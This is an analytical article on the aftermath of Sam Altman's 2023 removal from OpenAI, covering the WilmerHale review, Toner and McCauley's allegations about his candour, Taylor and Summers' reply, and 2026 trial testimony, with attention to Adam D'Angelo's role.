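The outgoing directors also obtained an inquiry. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, a journalist who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, said that they had demanded it as a condition of leaving. Altman said in his November message that D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers would all oversee it, which would have made D'Angelo a judge of his own decision. Taylor promised an independent committee in an accompanying message, and by 8 December its only members were Taylor and Summers. The committee hired WilmerHale, a large American law firm.

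WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the previous board. OpenAI thanked current and former directors for cooperating when it announced the review's outcome on 8 March 2024. D'Angelo was the only sitting director who had taken part in the firing, so he very probably gave the lawyers an account of it, but OpenAI has not published one.

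The published summary is more favorable to the directors than the usual retelling suggests. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", had believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems, and had not foreseen the upheaval. The firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust. It ruled out worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast the company was developing them, the state of its finances, and what it had told investors, customers and partners. Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded the board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

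WilmerHale's findings on procedure were harsher. The directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, "without a full inquiry" and without letting Altman respond. That is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" they had claimed in November. Yet WilmerHale concluded that their statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The two findings are compatible only because the second concerns the directors' reasons for acting rather than how carefully they had investigated.

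If the statement accurately recounted the directors' rationales, then they did dismiss Altman because they thought he had not been candid with them. The summary contains no finding on whether they were right. The list of concerns WilmerHale ruled out doesn't settle this either, because it covers OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and partners but omits Altman's statements to the board. The firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct much less serious than the kind that mandates removal.

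A full report might have settled this, but OpenAI released only a summary. Farrow said he had confirmed that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings, which many legal experts he consulted found extraordinary. He contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. A company may avoid a written report simply because opponents can demand it in a lawsuit. Without one, however, outsiders could not compare the evidence with the conclusion.

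The committee's independence is also open to question. Altman had proposed both of its members and had proposed that Taylor run the investigation. But Smith had objected to Summers because he could not predict what Summers would decide. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence, though he was too removed from the process to judge its integrity. Taylor and Summers later defended the review's scope in The Economist, in reply to Toner and McCauley.

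D'Angelo appears to have joined the endorsement that followed. OpenAI announced that the board, on the committee's recommendation, had "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, and quoted Taylor: "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI." Taylor chaired the board, which had consisted of him, Summers and D'Angelo. By "we" he could conceivably have meant only the committee, but the company reported no dissent or recusal by D'Angelo.

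It is less clear how much D'Angelo knew when he endorsed Altman. The summary describes WilmerHale briefing the committee, which then made its recommendation to the full board, but does not mention a briefing for D'Angelo. He did have his own knowledge of the events and had worked with Altman for the four months since. He could also have endorsed Altman in March even if he still thought the firing was justified, because removing Altman again would have risked another revolt.

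Altman rejoined the board at the same time, along with three new directors. D'Angelo was still a director in May 2026, when GeekWire listed the eight members of what is now the OpenAI Foundation's board. Summers had resigned in November 2025 over his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein. Of the six people who were directors on the morning of 17 November 2023, only Altman and D'Angelo remained.

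## The reasons Toner and McCauley gave from May 2024

Toner and McCauley explained the firing in an article that The Economist published on 26 May 2024. Two days later, the podcast The TED AI Show released an interview with Toner, which she had recorded a few weeks earlier. In a post that Fortune reproduced, she described it as her first long interview since the investigation closed. D'Angelo, who was still on OpenAI's board, did not co-write the article and has given no comparable interview.

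In the interview, Toner listed incidents to explain why she and the other directors stopped believing Altman. The article makes a separate, broader argument that the public cannot rely on AI companies to govern themselves, and uses OpenAI as an example.

### The argument about self-governance

Toner and McCauley wrote that Altman's "long-standing patterns of behaviour" had increasingly kept the board from upholding OpenAI's mission, according to Capital Brief. They added that several senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". According to Editor & Publisher, they also wrote that his conduct had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols".

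Kachwala's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Reuters, 2024) reported that Toner and McCauley stood by Altman's dismissal and saw his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), they concluded that profit incentives shape what AI companies do, so OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not serve the public good without regulation.

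This argument against leaving oversight to a company's own directors depends less on the incidents than it seems to, because it holds whether or not Altman misled the board. If he did, directors with clear legal power to dismiss him tried to use it and lost within five days, and if he did not, they nearly destroyed the company over a mistake.

It is harder to generalise from OpenAI to other companies, because it is only one case and a better-prepared board might have won. But few companies have given their directors as much formal independence from investors as OpenAI did, so there is little reason to expect a board elected by shareholders to do better.

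Some later evidence supports what the article said about safety staff. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in May 2026 that the company disbanded her team at the end of 2024 and also disbanded its Superalignment team. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she also said that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked "the same kind of safety experience". But OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

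### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

"We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in the interview. Nobody seriously disputes this. The disagreement is over whether it mattered.

Altman answered that OpenAI had not expected the launch to take off as it did, and that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had already been available for about eight months. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a blog post that checks her claims one by one, quotes a report in The Atlantic that supports his claim about low expectations. Some employees had started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

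Whether this was misconduct depends on what the directors had asked Altman to report, and nobody has published a rule or instruction that he broke. On its own, it is a weak reason to dismiss a chief executive. Toner offered it as one example of a habit that had lasted for years, so it helps justify the dismissal only if the other examples are sound.

When she said "the board" was not informed, she almost certainly meant the outside directors, including D'Angelo, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company and presumably knew. She did not say how D'Angelo found out or whether he objected.

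As her next example, Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, while "constantly" claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

OpenAI has confirmed that Altman owned the fund. In February 2024 the company said it had put the fund in his name because that was the easiest way to start quickly, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. It also said he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April he no longer owned it.

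The second half of Toner's complaint is harder to check. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI", which was true but narrower than a claim to have no financial interest. The blogger looked for a public statement of the broader claim and found none. Toner may have been thinking of what Altman said in board meetings, in which case minutes or emails could show whether he made the claim.

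OpenAI's answer addresses whether Altman stood to make money, but not whether he told the directors that he personally owned a fund bearing the company's name. They had good reason to want to know this. If Toner is right that he kept it from them, he also kept it from D'Angelo, but no source reports that D'Angelo complained about it.

### Safety approvals and the release in India

In the interview, Toner also said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the directors could not know how well those processes worked. She gave no example, and the blogger reasonably concluded that this could be serious but that outsiders could not check it.

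Ronan Farrow later gave an example from his New Yorker investigation of Altman. In late 2022, Altman allegedly told the directors that a safety panel had approved features in the forthcoming GPT-4 model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved "the most controversial features", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

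This is probably the most important incident because it directly fits the board's public charge. Unlike in the GPT-4 Turbo episode, Altman allegedly made the false statement to the directors themselves, and one of them checked it.

Toner's documents would settle whether the safety board had approved the features, but not whether Altman knew that it had not. Robertson and colleagues reported that Toner, in her deposition, described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If those methods were still slapdash in 2022, an executive could more easily have been wrong about the safety board's decisions without lying.

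If the account is right, Altman presumably misinformed D'Angelo too, since he was a director at the time. Toner asked for the documents. Knowing whether she showed them to D'Angelo then, or only when the four began discussing Altman's removal, would help show how long he had doubted Altman.

The release in India also involved GPT-4. Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of the model there through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026), a TechCrunch report, lists this deployment among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman. Campbell was concerned about the precedent, because OpenAI would need people to follow its safety process reliably once models became more powerful, though she did not think this model posed a huge risk.

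Campbell's testimony supports the claim that the review did not happen in time, but Microsoft made the release. The release counts against Altman's candour only if he knew about it and kept it from the directors. Campbell worked on safety and was not a director, so she was not the obvious person to establish that. TechCrunch also does not identify which directors regarded the release as a red flag, so its report is not evidence of D'Angelo's view in particular.

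The WilmerHale review found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety. These incidents are compatible with that finding if the directors were more concerned about the false or missing information than about the danger of the product, which is how Toner described it in the interview.

### What two executives told the directors

Toner said that in October 2023 two executives suddenly began describing experiences with Altman they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They told the directors that they could not trust him, that he was creating a toxic atmosphere, and that he was not the right person to lead the company to AGI. They used the phrase "psychological abuse". They saw no point in giving him feedback because they did not believe he could or would change.

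She did not name them in the interview, but The New York Times had already reported that Murati and Sutskever had raised concerns. Sutskever's lawyer had said that claims he had approached the board were "categorically false". Murati's lawyer had said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its decision. Murati had told staff that individual directors had asked her for feedback, and that everything she told them was "feedback Sam already knew".

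Toner anticipated this in the interview. She said the two had "since tried to minimize what they told us", although they had sent the directors screenshots and other documentation at the time.

Sutskever's memo largely supports Toner's account of him. His lawyer's denial could be literally true only if the directors had always approached Sutskever first, and Toner has testified that he approached her. Her account of Murati is harder to support, because Murati testified that her concerns were about management, which is very different from telling directors that Altman should not lead the company to AGI. The phrase "psychological abuse" comes from Toner's recollection, and she did not say whether Sutskever or Murati had used it. Altman said only that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events.

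Of the incidents, the executives' complaints are the most clearly connected to D'Angelo, because Sutskever named him as the director who had most likely asked for the memo. Murati also said that directors had come to her, though she did not say which ones. If both are right, the independent directors were seeking evidence by that autumn, and D'Angelo probably took part.

Toner weakened her case by bringing up Altman's departure from Y Combinator. She said it had fired him from his job there, which was "hushed up at the time". Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, denied this and said Altman had been told that if he was going to run OpenAI full time, Y Combinator should find someone else to run it, and he agreed. Graham had already told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that "fired" was the wrong word, so Toner could have found the denial before she spoke. Being made to choose between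 two jobs isn't quite the same as leaving freely, but it isn't evidence that Altman deceived anyone.

D'Angelo had seen a version of the Y Combinator story before he voted, because Sutskever's memo included a third-hand account of it. Toner also said that managers at Loopt, Altman's first startup, had twice asked its board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". The board kept him. The Wall Street Journal first reported the requests in December 2023, citing anonymous sources, more than a decade after they were made.

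Toner included D'Angelo in two of her claims. She said that "all four of us" had stopped believing Altman, and that it was clear "to all of us" that he would do everything in his power to undermine the board if he learned of their plans. She said they therefore told almost nobody except their lawyers. When the blogger assessed the interview, none of the other three had disputed her account of their shared conclusion. This is some evidence for her account, but D'Angelo was a sitting director who worked with Altman and had obvious reasons not to comment either way.

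### The reply from Taylor and Summers

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers answered in The Economist on 30 May. They did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI, and wrote that both women had given "ample input" to the WilmerHale review. They repeated the review's finding that safety concerns had not led to the firing. Kachwala quoted them as having found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" during six months of nearly daily contact with the company.

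Toner said that Altman had lied to the old board, but Taylor and Summers replied by describing how he behaved towards the new one, during months when he had every reason to be careful. They defended the ChatGPT launch by pointing out, as Altman had, that GPT-3.5 was already available. They regretted that Toner "continues to revisit issues" that, in their view, the review had examined thoroughly.

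Despite the tone of the exchange, Taylor and Summers agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation, which was the practical conclusion of the article they were answering. The two sides still disagreed about whether Altman had deserved to lose his job.

D'Angelo signed neither article. Reuters attributed the reply to "OpenAI's board members", which could easily be read as including him, but "we" in the reply referred to Taylor and Summers. His absence means little, because the board had seven members by then and the other four did not sign either. Taylor and Summers were the natural people to defend the review because they had run the committee that oversaw it. D'Angelo would have been an awkward choice, because he would have been disputing the reasons his former colleagues gave for a decision he had shared.

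### The firing at the 2026 trial

Musk's lawsuit brought much of this into court. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the charity's mission, and also sued Microsoft. Two civil claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. According to NPR's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Musk wanted the defendants to give up to $150 billion to the non-profit and Altman and Brockman to be removed from their jobs. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used the firing mainly to attack Altman's credibility, citing Toner, Murati and Sutskever as well as criticism from earlier in Altman's career.

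McCauley gave her fullest public account of the decision in recorded testimony, which the jury watched on 7 May. She said the board had "buckets of concerns": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and what senior leaders were telling the directors. She said his behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events" and that other people at the company were "copying" his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice. After the firing, she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "there's been an evil coup".

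McCauley could also give evidence about Toner's allegation that Altman had lied to push Toner off the board. In 2024, Toner was the only named person making that allegation. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley discussed a pattern of Altman misleading the board, and gives as an example his false claim to another director about McCauley's intentions towards Toner. McCauley knew her own intentions, but she would still have had to learn from the other director what Altman had said about them.

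The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI, too, used McCauley's testimony, playing parts of her deposition and Murati's to show that company leaders believed they needed massive outside investment to pay for computing power.

Murati's most damaging evidence was her sworn answer that Altman had not told her the truth about GPT-4 Turbo. But she never came to think that removing him had worked. According to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), on the Chinese site Ifeng, she told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly after the firing. In a deposition cited in the same article, Toner described Murati as watching which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind.

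Sutskever appeared in person on 11 May and confirmed what he had written about Altman. He said he had spent months gathering evidence, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. If he was already doing so when D'Angelo asked him for screenshots, D'Angelo did not start the effort and may simply have wanted to see what Sutskever had.

Altman testified the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" and that Altman replied, "I believe so." Molo also cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said Altman was not trustworthy, DW reported. Asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman said, "I do not think so."

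Altman criticised how the board had handled the firing, spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He was denying intent, not that the directors had received wrong or incomplete information from him, which is most of what Toner and McCauley alleged. He and the two women would still disagree about why it kept happening.

Brockman testified at the trial that he had supported removing D'Angelo from the board, or at least having him recuse himself from some matters, because of a conflict involving Quora, according to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. The board had faced a similar question before, when several directors wanted Shivon Zilis to leave because of her ties to Musk. It held a vote, and she stayed.

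Brockman's testimony is compatible with Altman's public defence of how D'Angelo handled the conflict, but it shows that at least one director thought disclosure was not enough. D'Angelo had also supported removing Brockman from the board, so Brockman was not a neutral witness. If D'Angelo knew that Brockman wanted him out, he had his own reason to worry when Altman moved against Toner, but Brockman's reported testimony does not establish that D'Angelo knew.

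D'Angelo is not among the witnesses named in press coverage of the trial, and no sworn account of the firing from him has become public. The jury therefore heard from the other three of the four directors who removed Altman, two on video and one in person, and heard about D'Angelo only from other people.

On 18 May the jury found against Musk. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Neither claim required the jury to decide whether Altman had misled the board in 2023 or whether the directors were right to dismiss him, so a juror could have believed all of McCauley's testimony and still found against Musk.
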